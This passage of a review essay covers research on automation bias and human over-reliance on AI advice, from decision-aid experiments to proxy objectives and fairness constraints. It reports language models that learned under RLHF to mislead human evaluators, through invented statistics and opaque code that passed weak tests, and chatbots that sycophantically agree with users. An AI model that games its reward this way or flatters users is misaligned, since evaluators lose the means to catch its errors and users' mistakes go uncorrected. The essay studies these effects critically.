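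The curve has the predicted shape, but it is poor evidence about automation bias because it combines switches to right advice with switches to wrong advice. People at the top of the index might switch less because they recognise bad advice or because they ignore all advice. The data are also sparse at the top of the index, which runs from 0 to 1. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, and three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31.

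A further analysis separated helpful switches from harmful ones. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of helpful switches rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. The claim that knowledge improves judgement fits this result better than it fits the main curve, although the result covers only part of the sample.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the original experiment, surveyed in 2022, who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer from the image, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the public in 9.0%. Those trials include ones where the advice was right. In a regression limited to trials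 with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The cadets knew more about AI, but this does not appear to explain why they made fewer errors. In the regression, being a cadet predicted fewer errors, whereas AI background, attitudes to AI and accuracy in practice had no significant effect. The regression tested only a straight-line effect of AI background, so it could have missed a peak in the middle like the one in the original study. Military training might explain the gap, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but so might the cadets' motivation or the three years between the surveys.

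They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they treat as algorithm aversion. But random assignment implies that only about half of the trials had correct advice, so participants would have had to reject roughly nine-tenths of it to reach that figure. The count probably includes trials in which participants already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change.

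### How good do users think they are?

Users' false beliefs about their own ability should matter as much as their false beliefs about the system, because people who underrate themselves have more reason to defer to it than people who overrate themselves. Horowitz and Kahn used practice scores as a stand-in for self-confidence. Participants who got no practice rounds right changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. This fits that expectation, but people who fail every practice round have good reason to doubt their answers, so it isn't evidence that they underrate themselves.

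He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 participants multiple-choice logic questions and advice from an AI system that was right two-thirds of the time. After six questions, the researchers compared each person's estimate of their own score with the actual score. People who had overrated themselves switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who had judged themselves accurately. Those who overrated themselves also got fewer questions right, 45% compared with 61%.

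Participants who overrated themselves therefore tended to under-rely on the system, the opposite of automation bias. It is unclear which caused which, though, because He and colleagues measured reliance and self-assessment on the same six questions. Participants who rejected good advice for some other reason would have scored lower, making them more likely to be counted as overrating their performance.

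Contrary to the other half of the prediction, underrating oneself did not lead to automation bias in this experiment. People who had underrated themselves switched in 50% of disagreements, about as often as accurate self-assessors, and were better at keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A user who correctly judges her own accuracy and the system's can still go wrong when she combines her assessment with its output. Correlation neglect is the error of treating advice as independent evidence when it rests on information the user has already taken into account. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give an example of how much independence matters. A disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of the two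 has assessed a patient and flags the disease, the probability that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it and their judgements are independent, the probability is 83.1%.

Now suppose the AI reads the same X-rays as the doctor in the same way, so that it flags exactly the patients she flags. Its agreement adds no information, and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who takes the AI for an independent second opinion will believe the probability is 83.1%, almost thirteen times the correct figure.

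Amin and colleagues show that the effect of any assistance splits into two parts:

improvement in decisions = value of the advice − penalty for misusing it

They measure improvement as a reduction in expected loss, such as the squared error of an estimate. The value of the advice is the improvement an ideal user would get by adding it to what she already knows. This value is never negative, because she can ignore useless advice, but it can be small even if the program is highly accurate on its own, because the program may mostly repeat what she knows. The penalty is the expected loss from the gap between the ideal user's decision and the real user's. Assistance therefore makes decisions worse exactly when the penalty exceeds the value.

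To work out the penalty for correlation neglect, Amin and colleagues assume that the user and the AI each average many small, independent cues about the true answer. For the pathologist, these might be the size and staining of cells in different parts of a slide. The overlap, λ, is the share of the program's cues that she already has. She knows how precise each estimate is but treats the two as independent. Precision is 1 divided by the variance. Let τ₀ be the precision of what she knew before looking at the slide, τ_H the precision of her own reading, τ_A that of the program's, and T the sum of all three. Her expected squared error is then:

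without the program: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)

with the program: 1 / T + 2λτ_A / T²

Suppose τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, the program is half as precise as her own reading (τ_A = 0.5), and she already has three-quarters of its cues (λ = 0.75). Her expected error is 0.50 without the program and 1/2.5 + 0.75/6.25 = 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.52 with it. An ideal user would have used the advice to cut the error by 0.011, to about 0.489. Misusing it puts her error 0.031 above that, so she ends up 0.02 worse off, even though the program gave her some new information.

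In this model, if λ is below one half, advice helps however weak the program is. If λ is above one half, advice helps only if τ_A is greater than (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), which equals 1 in the example. The program would then have to be more precise than the pathologist's own reading, and with this much overlap, a program that precise does better alone than with her.

Amin and colleagues ran no experiment of their own. They rely on earlier work, including a 2017 experimental study by Enke and Zimmermann, for evidence that people neglect correlation, and they leave measuring the overlap in real tasks to future research. They prove that informative advice can harm a user who does not overestimate the system's accuracy, but they do not establish how often this happens.

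Researchers may also miss correlation neglect when they use the usual measures of automation bias. If the same misleading cue leads the pathologist and the program to the same mistake, she was wrong before she saw the advice. Researchers would therefore record no negative consultation, although the program's agreement may have stopped her from looking again.

### Language models

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before giving its final answer. When a team started with a wrong answer and one agent agreed with it, the rate of under-reliance on correct AI suggestions rose to 64.5%. Gor and colleagues attribute this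 to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Teams may instead have counted the agent's agreement as independent support for their answer, and the tournament cannot separate the two explanations.

Overall, the teams erred more by ignoring the agents than by following them. They missed 3.9% of opportunities to adopt a correct suggestion and over-relied on misleading ones at a rate of 1.7%. This runs against the common worry that people believe whatever a language model tells them, but the players were experts who could discuss each answer with teammates and had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. A person who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject has none of these protections.

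When the players and the AI disagreed, choosing between their answers by the model's stated confidence did little better than chance. On one question, a team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87%. The team had already answered nitrogen and kept it, but a user without an answer of her own might reasonably have chosen carbon.

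Players also tended to trust explanations that quoted the question or resembled it on the surface, although coherent reasoning and a sound understanding of the question were better signs that an answer was right. Users can therefore misjudge a particular answer even if they know the model's average accuracy, and models trained to win users' approval may learn to supply the features people trust. But explanations that cited specific clues helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. The agents used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may state their confidence more accurately.

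### Knowing that a system errs and knowing where

If misjudging a system causes over-reliance, knowing more about it should reduce over-reliance, but much depends on what users learn. The program discussed earlier is right on 97% of familiar slides and 52% of slides from other laboratories. Suppose a pathologist is right 92% of the time and knows only that the program's average is 88%. Ignoring effort, she does best to make every estimate herself. If she knows how the program's accuracy differs between the two groups, she can accept its answer on familiar slides and make her own estimate on the rest. Her accuracy then rises to 0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.92 = 96%.

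People who know only that a system makes mistakes often do not change their behaviour, as with Skitka's students and McNeill. Gaole He and colleagues tested a tutorial that gave participants the correct answers and explained their mistakes, partly to show that the AI's advice could be wrong. Among participants who had overrated themselves, accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, which was not statistically significant. Among those who had underrated themselves, it fell from 73% to 55%.

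He and colleagues suspect that the tutorial gave the second group an illusion of being better than the AI. Chance is a simpler explanation for at least part of the drop. People who underrate their performance tend to have scored well, and unusually high scores on six questions usually fall on the next six, with or without a tutorial. When He and colleagues compared everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who did not, they found no significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

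There is less evidence on whether users know where a system errs, but it is more encouraging. In an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, which He and colleagues cite, a brief lesson on how a model's performance can differ between kinds of data reduced over-reliance on the model in cases unlike its training data. In the trivia tournament, teams could also mute an agent, which stopped it from answering on its own for the rest of a game. They muted agents up to 30% more often on topics where the agents were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting agents than they would have by leaving them active.

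But the teams were slow to apply what they learned. They made 73% of their muting decisions later than they would have with perfect foresight, often after the agent had already lost them points. The game also gave them quick feedback on whether an agent's answer was right, which many users of decision-support systems lack. A pathologist may not learn for months, if ever, that a program was wrong about a slide, so she has little chance to discover which kinds of slide it gets wrong.

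## How does a wrongly specified objective mislead users?

A pathologist who seldom learns which of a program's answers were right has to rely on the accuracy figure its developers publish. That figure will mislead her if they measured the wrong thing. A model's objective has to be something a computer can calculate, but what users care about is often hard to record, so developers use a proxy target, a recorded outcome that stands in for it. A model can predict the proxy accurately and still give bad advice.

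A wrongly specified objective causes automation bias only if it makes people more likely to accept wrong output. Otherwise, it is only a defect in the software. The cleanest test is to compare how often people accept the same mistakes from models trained on different objectives.

### Testing a model on its own proxy

Developers usually test a model on cases they held back from training, and those cases carry the same kind of label as the training cases. If the label is a proxy, the test result may accurately measure how well the model predicts the proxy, but it doesn't measure how well the model predicts what the user wants to know.

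Suppose developers train a tumour-cell program on estimates that pathologists made by eye, and these fall on the correct side of 25% for 90% of slides. The program matches the estimates on 95% of test slides, so the developers advertise an accuracy of 95%. If its departures from the estimates have nothing to do with the mistakes in them, it is really right on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of slides. (The second term covers slides where the estimate was wrong and the program disagreed with it.)

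The pathologist in the accept-or-solve model is right on 92% of slides, with B + L at 10 and an effort of 0.5. Her extra accuracy over an 86% program is worth 0.6, which exceeds the effort, so she should make her own estimates. But the program is advertised as 95% accurate, which is better than she is, so she accepts all its answers and makes 14 mistakes per 100 slides instead of 8. Her reasoning is sound, and she could find the problem only by learning where the labels came from.

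Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* describes a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm widely used in the United States to help decide who enrols in health care programmes. The algorithm gave white patients higher scores than Black patients with the same health profile because its developers had used past health care costs as a proxy for need, and average spending is higher for white patients.

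A test against costs would miss this problem. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one ran up $12,000 in bills and the other, who had trouble getting appointments, ran up $7,000. A model that predicted both bills to the dollar would rank the second patient as less in need, and the test would record no error.

The finding shows that the scores were inaccurate measures of need. It does not show whether a nurse would have trusted a low score for a visibly sick patient. She might well have trusted it if the screen called the number a measure of need or risk and did not mention costs, but that is an inference.

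A proxy can also feed users' own opinions back to them. Suppose a hospital wants an early alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers count a past patient as septic from the moment a doctor ordered treatment for it, and the model's inputs include orders for blood tests. Doctors order those tests when they already suspect sepsis, so the model can perform well on this measure by detecting their suspicion. A doctor orders the test, the alarm goes off, and she mistakes it for a second opinion. This is the extreme case of the overlap that Amin and colleagues modelled, in which an accurate program gives the user no new information. The risk score would stay low for patients nobody suspects of having sepsis, who most need an alarm. If the lack of an alarm reassures the staff, the result is an omission error.

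Some proxies use a factual description in place of a judgement. In a 2023 *Science Advances* study, Balagopalan, Ghassemi and colleagues trained models to decide whether photographs showed a breach of an office dress code that banned short shorts and short skirts. For one version, annotators only described the clothes, and the researchers counted every "short skirt" as a violation. For the other, annotators read the dress code and judged each outfit themselves. The models trained on descriptions were harsher than those trained on judgements, and the researchers found the same difference in models that checked school meals against a cafeteria's standards.

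Suppose annotators describe 40 of 100 outfits as breaking the rule but, when asked for a verdict, judge only 30 of those 40 to be violations. A model that reproduces the descriptions perfectly scores 100% when tested against them, but people would have judged a quarter of the outfits it flags to be acceptable.

The verdicts are not obviously the better labels. The researchers suggest that people are more careful with a verdict because a wrong one can harm somebody. The annotators' leniency might reflect good judgement about borderline cases, or just reluctance to enforce a rule. Either way, a manager who receives the model's output needs to know which question the annotators answered. The experiment compared labels and the models trained on them, so any conclusion about how such a manager would behave is again an inference.

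Even a carefully chosen objective can mislead users who do not know about it. Manley (2020), in *Machine learning and the myth of neutral decision making*, describes a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, developed with the University of Cambridge. Its designers gave more weight to "dangerous errors", such as granting bail to someone who then reoffends violently, than to "cautious errors", such as refusing bail to someone who would not have reoffended, so the tool makes about twice as many cautious errors as dangerous ones. Manley considers it good practice to set such weights openly, because equal weights are also a policy choice.

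An officer who knows only the overall accuracy could still misread the tool. Suppose it assesses 100 suspects and labels 25 high-risk. It makes 10 cautious errors, labeling low-risk suspects high-risk, and 5 dangerous ones, labeling high-risk suspects low-risk. It is right 85% of the time overall, but only 60% of its high-risk labels are correct (15 of 25). An officer who applies the overall figure to a high-risk label overrates it by 25 percentage points.

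A proxy objective may cause over-reliance by inflating a system's reported accuracy, which can happen as a matter of arithmetic. There is some experimental evidence that reports about a system's quality can change how people use it, including from Horowitz and Kahn, who found this effect when they described an adviser as well tested. But neither they nor the researchers who studied proxies gave users an accuracy figure measured on a proxy and counted how many wrong answers the users then accepted.

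### The most accurate model and the best partner

An objective can match the real aim exactly and still leave out the user. Developers normally train a model to be right as often as possible by itself. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) argues that this is the wrong goal for a system that only gives advice. If a user ignores the model when it is unsure and solves those cases herself, its accuracy on them doesn't affect the result. The model could therefore get worse on those cases and still be more useful to her, if it became more reliable on the cases where she follows it.

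Suppose a user is right 90% of the time. Model A is also right 90% of the time and equally confident about every case, so she cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones and accepts them all. Model B is right only 85% of the time, but it is confident in 70 cases out of 100 and right in 99% of those. She accepts its answers in those cases and solves the other 30 herself.

| Per 100 cases | Model A | Model B |
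|---|---|---|
| Right without the user | 90 | 85 |
| Answers the user accepts | 100 | 70 |
| Right among those | 90 | 69.3 |
| Cases she solves herself | 0 | 30 |
| Right among those | – | 27 |
| Right in total | 90 | 96.3 |
| Wrong answers she accepts | 10 of 10 | 0.7 of 15 |

The last row bears on the critic's objection. The user accepts all of model A's mistakes but only about 5% of model B's, even though model B makes more. She is just as careful and trusting with both models, and accepts an answer when the model seems reliable enough, but only model B gives her a useful signal of when that is. An objective can therefore change how often a person follows wrong advice without changing her attitude to the machine.

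Bansal and colleagues assume that the user follows the accept-or-solve rule, using the model's confidence in each case instead of its average accuracy. If B + L is 10 and solving a case takes 0.5 units of effort, a user who is right 90% of the time accepts any answer with a confidence of at least 0.90 − 0.5/10 = 0.85. She therefore accepts all of model A's answers and model B's confident ones. With model B, she gets 6.3 more right answers, worth 63 units, for 15 more units of effort.

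Model B's advantage depends on two assumptions. The first is that the user is as accurate on the 30 cases where the model has low confidence as on the rest. Cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too, and if she were right on only 69% of the 30, she would do no better with model B than with model A. The second is that the model's confidence reflects its accuracy. If model B also had high confidence on 10 of the 30 cases, but was no more accurate on them than on the other 20, the total would fall from 96.3 to about 92.5.

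To see whether training could produce models like B, Bansal and colleagues used four real datasets, on credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, and two artificial ones. They trained classifiers in the usual way and then retrained them to maximise the expected payoff of the human and the model together, which depends on the probability the model assigns to the right answer. On the hospital data, retraining a simple linear model lowered its accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and raised the expected payoff from 0.694 to 0.760. But the earned payoff, which depends only on whether each decision was right, fell from 0.800 to 0.765. The earned payoff fell in all eight comparisons on real data.

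The users in this work were simulated and perfectly rational, and in these comparisons they were always right when they solved a case themselves. The work therefore shows that the most accurate model is not always the best adviser, but not that developers can train a better adviser or that real people would rely on it more wisely.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a later experiment with people, supports part of the argument. It first reviews eight earlier studies of AI systems that explain their advice. In every one, the AI would have done better alone than with its human partner. On one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time and the AI 87.0%, but the two together were right only 74.6% of the time. A buyer who saw only the AI's accuracy would have expected too much from the pair.

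They then ran their own study, in which 1,626 participants judged the tone of beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, and a person and the AI together did better than either alone in every condition. Adding explanations to the AI's stated confidence brought no significant further gain, because it made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. The study varied what the screen showed but did not retrain the model for its users, so it did not test the effect of the objective.

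### Models trained on human approval

Developers often train language models on people's reactions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. The objective is approval, and people approve of answers that look right to them. If raters cannot spot a certain kind of mistake, the training does not discourage it, and it may reward whatever makes the mistake harder to spot.

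In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared two small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote computer programs. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes per question and access to the passage. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

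| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. More important for the objection, Wen and colleagues calculated acceptance rates only on questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, so the number of errors was the same. People still accepted more of those errors after training, which a defect that only produced more wrong answers could not explain. This is close to the clean test described at the start of the section.

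The evaluators tried at least as hard when checking the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the questions for both versions, and on the programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But training had made the remaining wrong answers harder to catch. The question-answering model had learned to support them with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The programs had become harder to read, so the students relied more on tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One passed every test an evaluator wrote for it but only 26.8% of those in the official set. Training had rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, because students in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4.

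To test whether reinforcement learning would have this effect whatever it rewarded, Wen and colleagues also trained the models with rewards for answers that were actually correct, then had people judge answers to 160 of the original 250 questions for each task. Acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had after training on the flawed rewards. On the question-answering task, this was partly because the model had not been trained to argue well, so its arguments were unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure.

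Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, dispute the claim that the original training was a standard procedure. They found that the code cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The model that predicted approval never saw the passage. Because neither model could tell which answer was right, the model being trained could learn little except how to persuade.

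Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three set-ups with complete passages, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose to more than 70%, and they found no sign that the model gained reward at the expense of correctness. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the model still did not trade correctness for reward. The missing text alone therefore does not explain the original result. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators. Wen's team replied that many companies shorten inputs this way, and that the team had withheld the passage to imitate raters who have no time to check long documents.

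The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but has less force against the claim that a bad objective can make people accept more wrong answers. A reward that does not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones is an extreme case of a badly specified objective, and evaluators accepted answers more often when models were trained on it. It is still unknown how large the effect would be with the better rewards and larger models that developers use now.

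Whether the evaluators showed automation bias depends on the definition. They did not record their own answers before seeing the model's, so the experiment can measure how often they accepted wrong output, but not how often the model led them to change a correct answer to a wrong one (a negative consultation). The narrower concept that Jovchevski and colleagues propose also excludes errors caused by an unreasonable workload, and three minutes is too short to read several thousand words carefully. The programming result is harder to dismiss on workload grounds, because those evaluators had ten minutes and could run the code. Under the behavioural definition, the evaluators over-relied on the model, and the objective was part of the cause.

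### Advice that agrees with the user

People also tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so training on approval may produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or praise them more than the facts justify. The resulting over-reliance is unusual because the bad advice comes partly from the user. If a pathologist wrongly puts a tumour share at 40% and asks a chatbot whether that seems reasonable, a reply that agrees leaves her error uncorrected. A count of negative consultations would miss this harm because her estimate was already wrong before she asked.

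*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) begins by measuring how common sycophancy is. The researchers gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had ruled against the writer of each post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

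Three experiments then tested how sycophantic chatbots affected 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who used a sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those whose version did not flatter them. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends, and they trusted the chatbot more. In the other two experiments, participants read a single reply to an imagined conflict, and the effects were larger.

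One of those experiments suggests that flattery has much the same effect whether it comes from a person or an AI. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, and this made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. However, participants who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected, so the same reply could do more harm if it came from a system with a reputation for neutrality.

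Sycophantic advice can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a person who forms a hypothesis, tells a chatbot about it and receives an example in return. An unbiased source would draw the example from the world, but a sycophantic one draws it from the user's hypothesis, so the example fits whether or not the hypothesis is true. A user who doesn't know this treats the example as new evidence.

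Suppose a hidden rule allows certain sequences of three numbers, and a user has seen 2-4-6. She thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers going up by two", which allows 10 sequences in this example, or "any even numbers", which allows those 10 and 90 others. The second rule is the true one. If she assumes that a chatbot picks examples at random from the sequences the rule allows, 8-10-12 is ten times as likely under the narrow rule (1/10 compared with 1/100), so she should be 91% confident in that rule after one such example and 99% after two. But if the chatbot picks only sequences that fit her guess, she would see the same examples under either rule. Sequences drawn at random from the true rule would refute her guess nine times out of ten.

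Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a rule-guessing game with GPT-5.1. When the chatbot presented random even-number sequences, 29.5% of participants found the rule. Only 5.9% did when it followed its default behaviour, about the same as the 8.4% when it was told to confirm their guesses. The default chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as an openly sycophantic one.

Confirmation cannot be the whole explanation, because participants whose guesses the chatbot deliberately contradicted succeeded only 14.1% of the time, half as often as those who saw random sequences. The experiment also does not show why the default chatbot behaved as it did. Approval training may be the cause, but a model might also continue 2-4-6 with 8-10-12 because that is the most familiar pattern.

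The broadest experiment so far had more reassuring results. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten tasks each from a set of 30 that included investing, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

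The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by Conlon and Schwardmann's measure, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Even so, talking to it moved people away from their initial leanings, and the gap between those who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. They think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its sycophancy. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further in the direction they already favoured.

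Flattery still had an effect. In the more sycophantic version, the 29-point difference grew to 59 points and the chatbot did less to move people away from their leanings, although its users did not end up significantly further apart than people who had no chatbot. This is compatible with the results of Cheng and colleagues, who compared a flattering chatbot with a non-flattering one but had no group without a chatbot. Flattery can make advice worse but still better than no advice. The two experiments also concerned different subjects, and most people know more than a chatbot does about their own quarrels but less about the stock market.

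In all three studies, the researchers varied flattery by instructing or modifying a finished model, or by showing people replies prepared in advance. Unlike Wen and colleagues, they did not train otherwise identical models on different objectives. Their experiments therefore show that flattery changes people's judgements, but not that approval training causes the flattery. The support for that claim comes from other evidence, including the finding that people prefer flattery.

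That preference may have a limit, since participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The ordinary one was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models from eight companies, and those models showed no clear trend towards more flattery over time. If users like some agreement but not too much, training on their ratings would make a model more flattering only up to a point.

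## What happens when social, cultural and political constraints are left out?

A model has an objective but lacks many of the constraints that limit how anyone may pursue it in real decisions. These constraints fall roughly into three kinds.

Social constraints come from people's circumstances, such as who is at home to look after a child. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a model that a Colorado county uses when someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect. The model uses past records to predict how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years, but it does not use the new allegation. If a grandmother moved in last week to look after the children, a social worker may reasonably see less need for a visit, but the score stays the same.

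Cultural constraints concern how people read behaviour or symptoms. A screening model trained on patients who describe depression as sadness may give a low score to a depressed patient from a community where people more often speak of pain and tiredness. A doctor who knew the community would recognise the illness.

Legal and political constraints include equal treatment. If a police force sends patrols wherever it expects the most arrests, a victim in a quiet district may have less chance of help than one in a busy district. *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018) gives this as an example of a public goal on which people disagree, so data cannot settle it. The law may settle part of the disagreement. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) defines indirect discrimination as a seemingly neutral rule that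 disproportionately harms a protected group. Sending patrols where the most arrests are expected could be such a rule if the districts differ in ethnic make-up.

Without the fact about the grandmother, the model's prediction is wrong, and testing the model for accuracy can reveal the error. Such testing can't reveal a missing rule. For example, a decision based on a patrol model's correct prediction may still be unlawful.

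### Why the forbidden plan looks best

Consider a benefits office that can make 100 inspections in two districts. Fraud occurs in 6% of claims in the first district and 4% in the second, and the office picks claims at random within each. If it makes x of its inspections in the first district, it can expect to find

0.06x + 0.04(100 − x) = 4 + 0.02x

cases of fraud. Each inspection moved to the first district adds 0.02 cases, so a model that maximises fraud found will recommend making all 100 there. Now suppose the office also has a duty to treat the districts equally, which nobody gave to the model.

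| Plan | Fraud found | Honest claimants inspected, first district | Honest claimants inspected, second district |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 in the first district | 6 | 94 | 0 |
| 50 in each district | 5 | 47 | 48 |

The official who receives the recommendation sees only the 6. If she proposes an equal split, the software shows a loss of one case and no gain, because it has no measure of equal treatment.

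Whatever the objective, removing a constraint leaves every permitted plan available and adds some forbidden ones, so the best score may rise but cannot fall. The model's recommendation can look better than the best permitted plan only if it breaks the missing rule, because any plan that obeyed the rule was already available. This holds exactly for the score that the model maximises, but a trained model's accuracy on new cases may rise or fall.

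Some developers deliberately accept a less accurate model. Veale and colleagues interviewed 27 people who built, managed or supplied machine-learning systems for public bodies in five countries. A lead modeller at a tax agency kept location out of the models, although the law allowed it and tax fraud varied between cities, because the agency did not usually want to investigate on those grounds. A modeller at a justice ministry left race out of predictions of reoffending, against the advice of a senior academic who pointed out how predictive it was. An auditor who uses the tax model gets slightly less accurate advice, but does not have to notice and correct a bias against particular cities.

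### How formal problem statements lose context

Computer scientists often leave out constraints as a by-product of abstraction, the practice of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. Abstraction lets programmers reuse the same method for loans, hiring and bail. But Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness is a property of a whole court or employer, and that a model is only one part of it.

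Their example is a tool that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. Its developers can guarantee that, at given thresholds, its recommendations will treat racial groups alike to within a stated margin. But they can't guarantee the same of the judge's decisions, which determine who is detained. For instance, the tool might recommend detaining 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. If the judge releases 10 of those 30 in one group and 2 in the other, the detention rates will be 20% and 28%, even though the recommendations treated both groups alike.

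Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap, because the developers drew the system's boundary too tightly and left out the judge. Another of the five traps they describe is that a tool can mislead when it is moved to a new setting, because each setting has its own assumptions. A tax official in Veale's study had this worry about a less wealthy country that was being offered ready-made models trained on other countries' data. The country seemed unprepared to pay for the staff needed to understand or adapt them.

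It is also a mistake to assume that a formula can capture fairness. An employer who dismisses someone because of her race breaks the law, but dismissing the same person for another reason may be legal. The outcome is the same in both cases, so no measure of outcomes can distinguish them. Some constraints therefore cannot simply be added to the model later, even if developers are willing. For such cases, Selbst and colleagues warn against assuming that the solution must involve technology.

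The remaining trap, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect, bears most directly on automation bias. A new tool can change the values of the people who use it. Judges sentence offenders for several reasons, including deterrence, rehabilitation and protecting the public by locking up dangerous people. A risk score measures only danger. If judges see it in every case, they may come to give danger more weight than the other reasons, and a recommendation that ignores rehabilitation will then seem more complete. Leaving something out could therefore make people more willing to accept the advice. Selbst and colleagues draw this possibility from sociological studies of earlier technologies, and they think it equally possible that judges will resist or ignore the tool.

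### The overseer's missing information

Public bodies often have an official review a model's advice as a safeguard. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, argue that this gives the official a political role without the information to perform it. They distinguish the people who choose the model and its social goals, such as ministers, from the caseworkers who make the final decision about each person. In an employment service, a minister may want to reduce unemployment while also helping disadvantaged groups gain qualifications. A caseworker who doesn't know how the minister weighs those aims cannot tell whether a jobseeker with poor prospects should get a place on a course, even with a perfect forecast of who will find work.

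An official may also be unable to see whether a goal is being met. Suppose an official in the benefits office's first district reviews the 100 claims chosen for inspection. Each looks like a reasonable choice, and nothing in the files shows that the second district has received no inspections. She can therefore check every file carefully and still approve a plan that breaks the equal-split rule. To restore the split, she would have to reject 50 claims that look no different from the other 50.

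Tschiatschek and colleagues illustrated the problem with simulated overseers and a standard dataset of 506 records on Boston housing. They trained classifiers to balance accuracy against penalties for unequal treatment, where the size of each penalty represented a political priority. Classifiers with a wide range of priorities disagreed with the chosen classifier on at most 1% of decisions, so an overseer who changes one decision in a hundred can replace one set of priorities with another. When simulated local overseers corrected decisions to match the recorded outcomes, accuracy rose from 0.45 to 0.55, but the penalty on one sensitive attribute rose from 6.65 to 7.99. The rise in the penalty could be chance, because both penalty figures have standard errors of nearly 0.6.

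They are mostly concerned with overseers who depart from the advice, but the shortage of information also affects those who follow it. An official who does not know the goal or cannot see the overall pattern has no evidence with which to challenge the model. If she accepts a mistaken recommendation, this may not count as automation bias under Jovchevski and colleagues' narrower definition, because nobody in her position could have recognised the error with reasonable effort.

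### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

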